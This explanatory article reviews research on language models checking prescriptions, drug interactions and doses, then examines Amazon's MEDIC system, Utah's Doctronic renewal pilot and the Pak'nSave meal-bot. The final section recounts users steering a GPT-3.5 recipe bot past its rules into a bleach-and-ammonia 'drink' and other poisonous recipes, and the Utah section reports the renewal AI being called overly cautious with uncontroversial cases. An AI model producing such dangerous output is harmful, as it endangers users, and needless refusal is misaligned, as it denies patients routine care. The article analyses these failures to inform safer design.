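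GPT-5 raised 726 alerts, about seven per patient, whereas UpToDate averaged 1.1 interactions per patient.

| UpToDate's grade for the pair | GPT-5's alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X: avoid combination | 21 | 3% |
| D: consider changing therapy | 59 | 8% |
| C: monitor | 262 | 36% |
| B: no action needed | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

GPT-5's precision was 11% when measured against UpToDate, because only 80 of its alerts concerned drug pairs that UpToDate graded D or X. GPT-5 also raised at least one serious alert for each of the 17 patients for whom UpToDate listed no serious interaction.

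The paper's headline figures are a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. To calculate them, the researchers dropped those 17 patients and counted grade D as "positive" and grade X as "negative" among the other 84. The figures therefore measure how well GPT-5 distinguished "major" from "contraindicated" interactions in patients who already had a serious interaction according to UpToDate. They don't show how often it caught interactions or raised false alarms.

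The figures are doubtful even as measures of how well GPT-5 sorted patients. UpToDate graded 54 patients D, and GPT-5 agreed on 44 of them, so its sensitivity was 81.5%. The published sensitivity of 69.8% is actually the precision, because it divides 44 by the 63 patients GPT-5 graded D. The paper also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is hard to reconcile with 84 of 101 patients having a serious interaction.

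Other counts in the paper give a rough catch rate. GPT-5 flagged 59 of the pairs that UpToDate grades D and missed 25, so it caught about 70% of them. This rate matches the published sensitivity only by coincidence.

### Using one checker to grade another

The 349 alerts on unlisted pairs are the hardest to interpret. Ceylan and colleagues treat them as a sign that GPT-5 exaggerates, and many probably are false alarms. But expert databases differ so much in what they list that another database would probably have supported some of these alerts. The researchers also chose not to count deliberate combinations, such as two or three epilepsy drugs, as interactions. They didn't tell GPT-5 to do the same, which may have added to its apparent errors.

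This problem affects any test that scores a model against a database. If the model finds a real hazard that the database omits, the test counts it as a false alarm, and if both miss a hazard, the test doesn't count it at all. Because the database gets a perfect score by definition, the test can show what a hospital would lose by replacing the lookup with a model, but not what it would gain.

The choice of reference doesn't explain all of GPT-5's excess alerts, though. UpToDate does list 297 of the pairs, with advice to monitor the patient or do nothing, but GPT-5 rated all of them major or contraindicated. It had only the medication lists, without doses, kidney function or other illnesses. Whatever the reason, a checker that rates nearly everything as serious doesn't help a doctor decide what to act on first.

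Models can instead be judged against experts. For *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons*, Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues (2025) invented 500 patients having a wisdom tooth removed. Each took a standard set of drugs for the operation, including an antibiotic and a painkiller, on top of long-term medicines such as anticoagulants or antidepressants. Three experienced surgeons graded every case separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. Five models then gave each case a single letter grade, where D or X meant that someone should act.

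GPT-5, tested on October 3, 2025, caught 98.0% of the cases that needed action but also flagged 43.3% of those that did not (a specificity of 56.7%). If one case in ten needed action, only about 20% of its warnings would be right. DeepSeek-Chat, a Chinese model tested in July 2025, raised no false alarms but missed 82% of the cases that needed action. It was the most dangerous checker, yet it would have ranked first by agreement with the surgeons, whose exact grade it matched in 50.6% of cases.

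The surgeons' verdicts were not fully independent of the databases. They could consult three reference works, and where these disagreed they took the most severe grade. That rule tends to favor a model that raises many alarms, because more of them count as correct. The single-letter grade also doesn't show the reason for it, so a model could get credit for a D after flagging the wrong pair of drugs. GPT-5's 98.0% is therefore the share of risky cases it caught, and it could have caught a smaller share of the interactions themselves.

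### Noticing a problem and getting the remedy right

A full medical record gives a model more chance to use context. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) selected 300 patients from the coded records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England, deliberately including many with complicated or risky prescriptions. They kept 277 after discarding faulty records. They tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, without a drug database for it to consult. An experienced clinician reviewed its output for every patient in October and November 2025.

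The clinician judged that 206 patients needed a change in treatment, and the model had flagged all of them. It had also flagged 12 of the 71 who needed none, a false alarm rate of 17%.

The model was much worse at identifying exactly what was wrong and what to do about it. It identified every issue correctly in 121 of the 206 patients who had a problem, and it also proposed a fully correct remedy for 71 of those 121, or 34% of the 206. Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, it got everything right for 46.9% of all 277 patients.

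Missing drug knowledge caused few of these failures. Normand and colleagues sorted 178 of them by cause and classified 25, or 14%, as factual errors. In three cases, for example, the model misdescribed Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, including once as an opioid. A lookup of each product's ingredients would prevent that kind of mistake.

The other 86% came from misreading the context. A frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them, which the clinician considered inappropriate for her. Another patient was prescribed 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, to make up a 3.75 mg dose that no single tablet provides. The model treated the second prescription as an accidental duplicate and advised stopping it. In a third case,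 it correctly identified amitriptyline as a poor choice for a woman with memory problems, but recommended stopping the drug at once instead of reducing it gradually.

The test's design probably contributed to some of these failures. The model received coded entries without doctors' notes, could not ask questions, and was instructed to recommend a specific action. The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One, a recommendation to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm.

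The perfect catch rate may also be too high. A single clinician did the reviewing with the model's output on screen, and may have overlooked whatever the model overlooked. In ten more runs, the model was also inconsistent about the patients it had first passed, flagging them 37% of the time. From such reruns, the researchers estimate that seeing the output first raised the clinician's agreement with the model by at least 7.9 percentage points.

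The study also tested fixed rules on the same records, using eight database queries based on published indicators of unsafe prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient with a peptic ulcer. The clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by these rules and agreed with the rule in 70% of cases. For two clear contraindications, the clinician agreed in all 15 cases. For a rule about missing liver tests, the clinician agreed in half the cases, because whether a late test matters depends on the patient.

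The clinician confirmed the problem that a rule had detected in 52 patients, and the model identified that problem in 43 of them. It flagged the other nine for something else, missing the problem that a simple query had found in each. This is good evidence for running both kinds of check, even when the model flags every patient who needs attention.

The model flags far more patients than the rules do. At any given time, the eight rules flag about 0.14% of patients. In a sample of patients whom no rule had flagged, the model flagged 46%, and the clinician agreed that 46 of the 51 of these flagged patients reviewed needed a change. A larger set of rules would find more. But a health service that already misses its targets for medication reviews could hardly act on alerts for nearly half its adult patients, even if most were right.

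### Models working alongside pharmacists

Most proposals keep a pharmacist in charge and use the model as an assistant. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Singapore with 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. The errors were adapted from ones hospital staff had recorded. An answer counted only if it named the right drug and problem, proposed an acceptable remedy and put the patient at no significant risk.

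Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on its own found 51% of the errors in the validation round. Six pharmacists averaged 46% unaided and 61% with the model's review. The gain is plausible but unproven, because a study this small could easily produce differences this large by chance (*p* = 0.38). Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model caught 52% on its own, and the pharmacists caught 66% with its help.

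Pharmacists did worse at one task with the model's help, identifying 43% of dosing errors compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between hospitals and that the model had learned from broad, uncurated text. Pharmacists may have trusted its advice over their own correct judgment. If so, their errors were not independent of the model's, and they were a weaker safeguard than when they worked alone.

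Giving models better references has had mixed results. Ong and colleagues connected five models to a search tool that retrieved passages from the hospital's drug guides. The four weaker models improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 51% to 49%. Ong and colleagues suggest that the search may have returned irrelevant passages, or that the model's training may have outweighed information that conflicted with it.

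Looking up drugs by their exact codes worked better in Shanghai. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used Qwen3-14B, a small Alibaba model that can run on a hospital's own server. For each drug code on a prescription, their system added the matching package insert to the model's instructions. If it found no match, it sent the drug to a pharmacist for review.

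The test covered 213 outpatient prescriptions from October and November 2025. The model's output contained a claim that contradicted the insert or accepted guidance on 19.7% of prescriptions without the inserts and 4.7% with them. Two junior pharmacists caught 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions unaided. With the system, they caught 98% and took half as long. The model alone flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, but also 15 of the 151 appropriate ones. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of those 15 false alarms, but they also dismissed one correct alert.

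These are the best results for any combination in this group of studies, but they don't cover drug interactions, because no prescription in the sample contained a clinically significant one. Most of the prescribing errors were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which the insert makes easy to check. Of the ten prescriptions on which the model still made false claims, eight involved interactions. The alerts would also be less precise where fewer prescriptions are inappropriate. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate and about 80% of the model's alerts were right. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% were inappropriate, 35% of the alerts would be right.

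Models look stronger in written exams. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave 27 pharmacists and 18 models, mostly from late 2024 to mid-2025, the same 100 questions on prescription review. On questions with one correct option, xAI's Grok-4 scored 94%, while pharmacists averaged between 83% and 90%, depending on rank.

Open questions, which presented a prescription and asked what was wrong with it, were far harder for both models and pharmacists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 0.431 out of 1, and the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.322. Scores were low partly because any answer that put the error in the wrong category got zero. The pharmacists also worked from memory on textbook cases, whereas at work they can look things up and call the doctor. The results support the NHS finding that leading models can recall a great deal about drugs but are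 worse at working out what is wrong with a particular prescription.

### Risks that come up in conversation

In all these tests, the model's task was to look for problems, but a chatbot that recommends a medicine has to notice the danger without being asked. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 2,443 simulated conversations between doctors and patients. In each one, the patient's condition or another medicine makes an otherwise suitable drug dangerous, and the conversation may only imply the risk. The model then chooses among three drugs: one unrelated to the symptoms, one that treats them but is dangerous for this patient, and a safe alternative.

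Random guessing would score 33%. The best of the eight models, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, chose the safe drug in 59.3% of the cases with a dangerous condition and 38.1% of those with a dangerous interaction. On interactions, the eight models averaged 28.2%, which is worse than guessing. This is possible because the dangerous drug fits the symptoms, so a model that matches drugs to symptoms without considering the rest of the conversation will pick it.

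Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to risks that are implied in the conversation but not stated. This is reasonable, but the test can't confirm it because they don't report separate scores for stated and implied risks. The answer key is also an imperfect yardstick. It counts a drug as safe if the researchers' database lists it for the same complaint and doesn't list the particular risk in the conversation, so a model that rejected the "safe" drug for another good reason would be marked wrong. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

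### Dosing questions that arithmetic can settle

Some safety questions need no clinical judgment once the facts are known. The label of Extra Strength Tylenol, which contains acetaminophen (paracetamol), allows 1,000 mg every six hours and no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Suppose someone took 1,000 mg at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. and wants another 1,000 mg at 2 a.m. The single dose is within the limit and six hours have passed, but the dose would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, which is over the limit. A few lines of code can make these three comparisons without error.

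*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DoseBench, a test of 230 such questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. Two people used the product labels to answer each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and they chose "ambiguous" mainly when the question left out a necessary fact. They agreed on 96.5% of the questions. Eight models each answered every question five times, and each model's most common answer to a question was the one counted. The table shows results for five of the models and for a program that always answers "no".

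| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Always "no" | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day. It checked the 4,000 mg daily total against a general daily maximum but did not check each dose against the 1,000 mg limit.

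GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, is the newest in any of these studies. It approved 14.9% of prohibited doses and correctly rejected only 48.2%. In most of the remaining cases it answered "ambiguous", which is safer than approval but leaves the person without a decision. It gave the same answer in 93.6% of repeated runs, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. Most of the other models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

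When Kousar and colleagues gave the models the dosing limits, all eight became more accurate, but six became worse at noticing missing facts. Giving the models a checklist for verifying the dose, the timing and whether any facts were missing reduced wrong approvals in all eight. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its overall accuracy fell to 30.9% because it called so many answerable questions ambiguous.

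A simple rule-based checker did much worse. It used fixed text patterns to find the drug, dose and times, then applied the label's limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions (16.5%) and got 34% of those right. The arithmetic is trivial, so it probably failed mostly at extracting the facts. People write things like "a couple of Tylenol around lunch", and no short list of patterns covers every such phrase.

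Language models often misapply limits that the rules apply reliably, but they can process any question, while the rules can't handle most of them. Kousar and colleagues did not test the obvious combination, in which a language model extracts the drug, doses and times, and a program does the arithmetic and asks the user for any missing facts.

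## Two pharmacy systems that confine a language model with fixed rules

Amazon Pharmacy, the retailer's online drugstore, has built a system in which a language model picks out the parts of a doctor's directions and fixed rules do the rest. These rules limit what the model can write. In Utah, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The state limits what the AI can decide through a list of permitted medicines and rules for passing cases to a doctor.

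### How MEDIC writes a direction

Doctors often write directions in abbreviations. A pharmacy technician retypes them in plain English for the patient, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends it back, the pharmacy records it as a near miss. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal. For example, patients take methotrexate capsules once a week, and a technician who types "daily" could cause a patient's blood cell counts to collapse.

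Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, which suggests wording that the technician can accept, edit or ignore. Suppose a doctor prescribes tablets with the direction "1 tab po qd for pain". MEDIC works in three stages:

1. Hundreds of pharmacy rules expand the abbreviations, giving "one tablet by mouth once daily for pain".
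2. DistilBERT, a small language model, labels the parts. "One tablet" is the dose, "by mouth" the route, "once daily" the frequency and "for pain" extra information.
3. Further rules look up the drug in a catalog, find that the direction needs a verb, add "take" and put the parts in a fixed order: "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain."

The model labels phrases and never writes sentences, so it can mislabel a phrase but can't invent a dose. The rules in the third stage also include five guardrails. If any one of them is triggered, the technician gets no suggestion and has to type the direction unaided.

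| What stops the suggestion | Example |
|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the catalog | The model extracts "apply" for a tablet |
| A part has more than one value | One tablet in the morning and two before bedtime |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "One tablet by mouth once daily", with no verb in the catalog to add |
| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
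| A tablet or capsule has no dose | "Take by mouth once daily" |

Amazon needed only 1,000 real directions to train the model. Specialists labeled the parts of each one, and software recombined the phrases into 10,000 artificial directions. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabeled six of 160,484 items. The test favored the model because the software built those directions from the same patterns and phrases as the training set.

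The catalog takes more upkeep. RxNorm, the drug vocabulary, is sometimes slow to add new products, so Amazon adds entries from a government directory that changes daily. The combined catalog covers about 99% of the medicines Amazon sells. Pharmacists and technicians also maintain Amazon's own drug records, which supply facts such as the preferred verb. When a technician rejects or heavily edits a suggestion, or a pharmacist sends one back, the case goes into a queue for specialists, who find the cause and correct the catalog or the training data.

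### What the guardrails contributed

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction themselves. One was T5, a small text-to-text model they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of doctors' directions and pharmacist-approved versions. The other was Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, with ten examples in its instructions. Reviewers read every suggestion for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used the suggestion. T5 made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and Claude made 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64).

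MEDIC's lead over T5 comes entirely from the prescriptions where its guardrails blocked a suggestion. They blocked about 20% of cases, and on the rest T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. For every 100 errors MEDIC made, T5 made 151, of which 58 were on prescriptions where MEDIC also gave a suggestion and 93 were on the blocked ones. T5's error rate was therefore about six times as high on the blocked prescriptions as on the others. Amazon rounds the blocked share to the nearest 20% for confidentiality, so the true multiple could be between about 4 and 14.

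This is good evidence that five simple rules can identify the prescriptions on which a model is likely to make mistakes. T5's confidence scores could not, because they were misleadingly high on these prescriptions. Combining the two systems would probably work better than using either alone. If MEDIC's guardrails had chosen the cases and T5 had written the directions, there would have been 42% fewer errors than with MEDIC.

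However, the test counts a blocked prescription as error-free, even though a technician must then type the direction and may get it wrong. MEDIC's real advantage over T5 is therefore smaller than 1.51, and could disappear if technicians do badly on these harder cases. Pharmacists who graded the errors by severity found no significant difference between MEDIC and T5.

Claude made 5.87 times as many clinically severe errors as MEDIC, including an extra bedtime dose of insulin that could have killed the patient. But Claude did not have the catalog. In a small follow-up, Claude and two other models of the time wrote better directions when their instructions included the drug's details. Because these models are old, the 4.38 figure is weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

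Pais and colleagues chart each guardrail's triggers as a share of all blocked suggestions and stress the importance of the catalog check. Their text gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how often each guardrail fired. Even a count of triggers would not show how many of the blocks were necessary.

Amazon then put MEDIC into its live pharmacy in place of an older system that also combined rules with a trained model. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). MEDIC offered suggestions for 18.3% more prescriptions, technicians adopted 28.5% more of the suggestions, and edits to adopted suggestions fell by 44.3%.

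This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could explain part of the improvement. Near misses also count only the errors that pharmacists catch, so if tidier wording made pharmacists less watchful, near misses would fall while more errors reached patients. The trial did not collect patients' reports, which could have revealed this. The 33% improvement also doesn't show what the rules add to a model, because the old system had rules too.

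MEDIC also compares what the technician typed with what the doctor wrote and flags any difference in meaning. In a test on 795 past errors, it caught 95.1%. The test doesn't provide a false alarm rate because every case contained an error, and Pais and colleagues acknowledge that live performance differed from the test result. MEDIC was less effective at catching errors in verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalog was incomplete.

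Amazon does not appear to have published newer results for MEDIC. The 2024 figures also leave out directions with two or more doses or schedules, which make up less than 2% of the total but carry more risk.

### Utah's list of permitted medicines

A technician and a pharmacist always review MEDIC's suggestions. Doctronic's system, which began renewing prescriptions in January 2026, is meant eventually to work without a doctor's approval. Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians decide on renewals, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for supervised trials.

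The main restriction is an allow-list. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, names 192 medicines and forbids the AI to renew any other. The AI can renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctors and pharmacists who advised the state also had several riskier medicines removed before the launch.

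An allow-list limits the damage an AI can do, whatever a patient says to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, mentions that outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. Even so, a patient who lies to the AI about symptoms should get nothing beyond another supply of a listed drug that someone has already prescribed.

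The exclusions are less strict than they sound. The list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that both drugs require blood tests for safe use. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring recent laboratory results before renewals of several others.

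A list of single drugs also can't rule out dangerous pairs. The list omits warfarin but includes the newer anticoagulant apixaban and the painkillers ibuprofen and diclofenac. The databases in the Emirati comparison gave different severity grades for apixaban with diclofenac. Doctronic told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it checks prescriptions against an interaction database. Whether this pair would stop a renewal depends on which database the company uses and which grade it treats as disqualifying.

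In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, law professor Michelle Mello says most of the medicines are low risk but warns that permission for one use of AI tends to lead to permission for many. Utah has moved quickly, with further pilots by Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI listed in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

Nolla's AI can issue a first prescription, which Doctronic's cannot. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that its allow-list is limited to a few acne treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Giving Nolla's AI more freedom to decide is sensible because a wrong decision is likely to do less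 harm than one by Doctronic's.

### When a case goes to a doctor

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system reads the photo and compares it with Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. If the record contains a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any recent changes, and decides whether a renewal is appropriate.

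The agreement also requires the AI to escalate cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds", contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time. The thresholds are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a fixed rule or a model controls several of the steps.

| Step | Rule or model |
|---|---|
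| Read the label in the photo | Trained image recognition |
| Check the drug against the list | Fixed rule |
| Compare the label with the pharmacy record | Database lookup; method of comparison not public |
| Interview the patient | Language model |
| Check for drug interactions | Database lookup, according to the company; cut-off not public |
| Decide whether to renew | Apparently a model trained on medical protocols |
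| Decide whether to involve a doctor | Not public, apart from a few triggers |
| Review conversations for quality | Language model |

If the threshold is a fixed rule, such as a blood pressure above a set number, an inspector can read it and predict what it will catch. If it is a model's estimate of "clinical complexity", the inspector has to run it on many cases to find out.

The state relies on doctors to review the AI's renewals in stages. Under the agreement, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Doctors review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, then a sample of 5% to 10% each month. The state has since made the first stage longer. Deseret News (2026) reported that it lasts until the system has refilled at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that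 each class leaves the first stage separately after 250 reviewed decisions. In both accounts, renewals of allergy drugs don't count toward the 250 required for blood thinners.

Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare harms. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the standard 95% bound of three divided by the number of cases. In the final stage, a dangerous renewal would have at least a 90% chance of going unreviewed.

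Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

### The requests that the AI did not complete

In October 2026 KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctors were approving every order for at least the first half of that period, so "completed" presumably includes renewals that the AI recommended and a doctor then signed. Because fewer than 600 renewals were completed in total, at most two of the nine drug classes can have reached 250.

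The published figures do not show what happened to the other 1,700 or more requests. Some patients may have asked for a drug not on the list, in which case the allow-list worked as intended. Others may have uploaded a photo the system could not read. The agreement sends those patients to a technical support address instead of a doctor, so they could end up with no medicine and no medical advice. Still others may have failed the identity check or given up.

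The remaining possibility is that the AI sent too many cases to doctors. The head of Utah's AI office called the system overly cautious and said it often passed uncontroversial cases to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those referrals would be false alarms in the sense used for hospital alerts, but one official's impression isn't enough to establish how many there were. Doctronic must tell the state each month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, and how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, so the state should be able to determine at least partly whether the AI was too cautious.

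Too much caution is safer than too little in a new system, and patients whom the AI turns down can have a free video visit with a doctor. But if three requests in four still need a person, the AI saves doctors little work, which undermines the reason for the pilot, and the company will be under pressure to loosen the thresholds. If it does, the safety record so far will be weaker evidence of the system's safety, because it comes from a version with stricter thresholds.

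Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient came to harm. But if doctors would approve 97% of the renewals that reach them, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 97% of the time. The doctors also review a decision that the AI has already made, which can sway them toward agreeing, as in the NHS study of medication reviews. The share of unsuitable renewals that the AI stopped would be more useful, but the company has not published it.

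In the same data, reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and on each of them two doctors disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, they make up more than 2% of that total. That is high for a process designed to handle only routine cases, though a disagreement doesn't mean that a patient was injured. About three months into the pilot, the state said Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

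The evidence from before the launch was about diagnosing patients who sought help for a new complaint, not deciding whether a long-standing prescription still makes sense. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. Language models did much worse at judging existing prescriptions in the medication reviews described earlier.

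### Information that the rules lack

The strongest objections to the pilot concern information about the patient that the AI lacks. In a letter of April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects and new interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state told them about the agreement only after the system was live.

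The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the design before launch. That reply addresses the board's concern only for the first stage. Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a letter to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

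The AI office's memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected but doesn't reliably show kidney function, blood pressure, a new pregnancy or a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone renewing an antidepressant. A prescription may also still look active after a specialist has recently stopped the drug. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, say that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

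Doctronic tries to fill the gap by asking the patient. In minutes of a licensing board meeting published by the State of Utah, the board's chair, Alan Smith, objects that the AI's conclusions can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out by accident or on purpose. Nearly all the herb users in the Vietnamese survey, for example, had not told their doctors about the herbs. Patients might be more open with a chatbot that asks directly, but nobody has published a comparison for Doctronic.

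The AI office defends the pilot by arguing that ordinary refills often involve no more information. Pharmacists in most American states can give an emergency refill from dispensing history alone, and busy clinics approve many requests with little individual review. Delay is also risky, because patients who run out of medicine may stop taking it. These are fair points, but the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot also covers long-term illness, where changes in test results matter most.

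The office considered requiring access to a patient's medical record, or a video visit if no record was available. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and note the reason if they refuse. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude the people the service could help most.

MEDIC lacks the same information, but it was never meant to judge whether a drug suits the patient. A more troubling gap is that it can miss a wrong direction that looks complete. If a doctor mistakenly writes "once daily" for methotrexate, the model is trained to extract exactly that. The direction has one dose, one route and one frequency, so four of the five guardrails wouldn't flag it. The catalog check would stop it only if the drug's entry included a frequency, and many entries cover only some parts of a direction. Comparing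 the technician's text with the doctor's wouldn't help either, because they would match, so the pharmacist has to catch the error.

In the later stages of Doctronic's plan, no doctor approves a renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist still sees that it came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor, but safety depends more on the rules. The memorandum proposes some much more specific rules than those in the original agreement. Before renewing apixaban or two other drugs that reduce clotting, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising and other bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, upcoming procedures, and whether the patient had recently started aspirin or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. For prednisone, a steroid, the AI could not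 renew short courses, and long-term users would need a visit at day 60.

An inspector can check rules like these line by line, and they give the AI no discretion once the patient has answered. But they still depend on the answer being correct. A patient on apixaban who has started taking Advil PM to sleep may not know that it contains an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and could answer no in good faith. Asking for the name of every product and looking up its ingredients would be safer, though the patient could still forget to mention one.

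## Recipe generators, allergens and household poisons

A list of permitted items can also protect a recipe generator, as the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave learned in August 2023. It had launched its Savey Meal-bot that June to help shoppers use up leftovers. Users entered at least three ingredients and got a recipe, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes* reports that the bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

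Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered water, bleach and ammonia, and the bot returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" with no warning. The Grocer's *How's this recipe for a refreshing drink?* reproduces the method, which was to pour the ammonia and bleach into a pitcher, stir in the water, wait five minutes and serve chilled. The Guardian's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (2023) named the wrong gas. Bleach and ammonia produce chloramines, while chlorine comes from mixing bleach with an acid such as vinegar, as the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains. Both gases can injure the lungs.

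Other people soon got the bot to suggest ant-poison sandwiches, bread coated in methanol and glue, and a stew with 500 grams of human flesh. The chain's parent company, Foodstuffs, told Newshub that it had already built in "rules to prevent the use of items that aren't ingredients" (*Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals*, 2023). These rules had failed, and Foodstuffs didn't explain whether they were written in code or were just instructions to the model.

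Pak'nSave then removed the box for typing ingredients and made shoppers choose from a fixed list. The recipes were still odd but no longer harmful. For example, DailyAI used the new version and got a recipe for "Spring Onion Brisket Cupcake Juice Marmite Hot Sauce Surprise".

GPT-3.5 could apparently identify the mixture as dangerous. When The Decoder's staff gave the same three ingredients to ordinary ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, it refused and cited toxic gases. The supermarket's app probably instructed the model to make a recipe from whatever the user entered, and this instruction outweighed the model's tendency to refuse. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas* describes a bot that used every ingredient, however badly it fitted. ChatGPT may also have had extra filters, so its refusal may not have come from the model alone. Still, a developer can't assume that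 a model that refuses a dangerous request in one product will refuse it in another.

### What a food list costs

A rule that accepts only ingredients on a list of foods would have prevented all this. It blocks bleach, glue and cat food without anyone having to think of them in advance, whereas a list of forbidden items would need an entry for each one.

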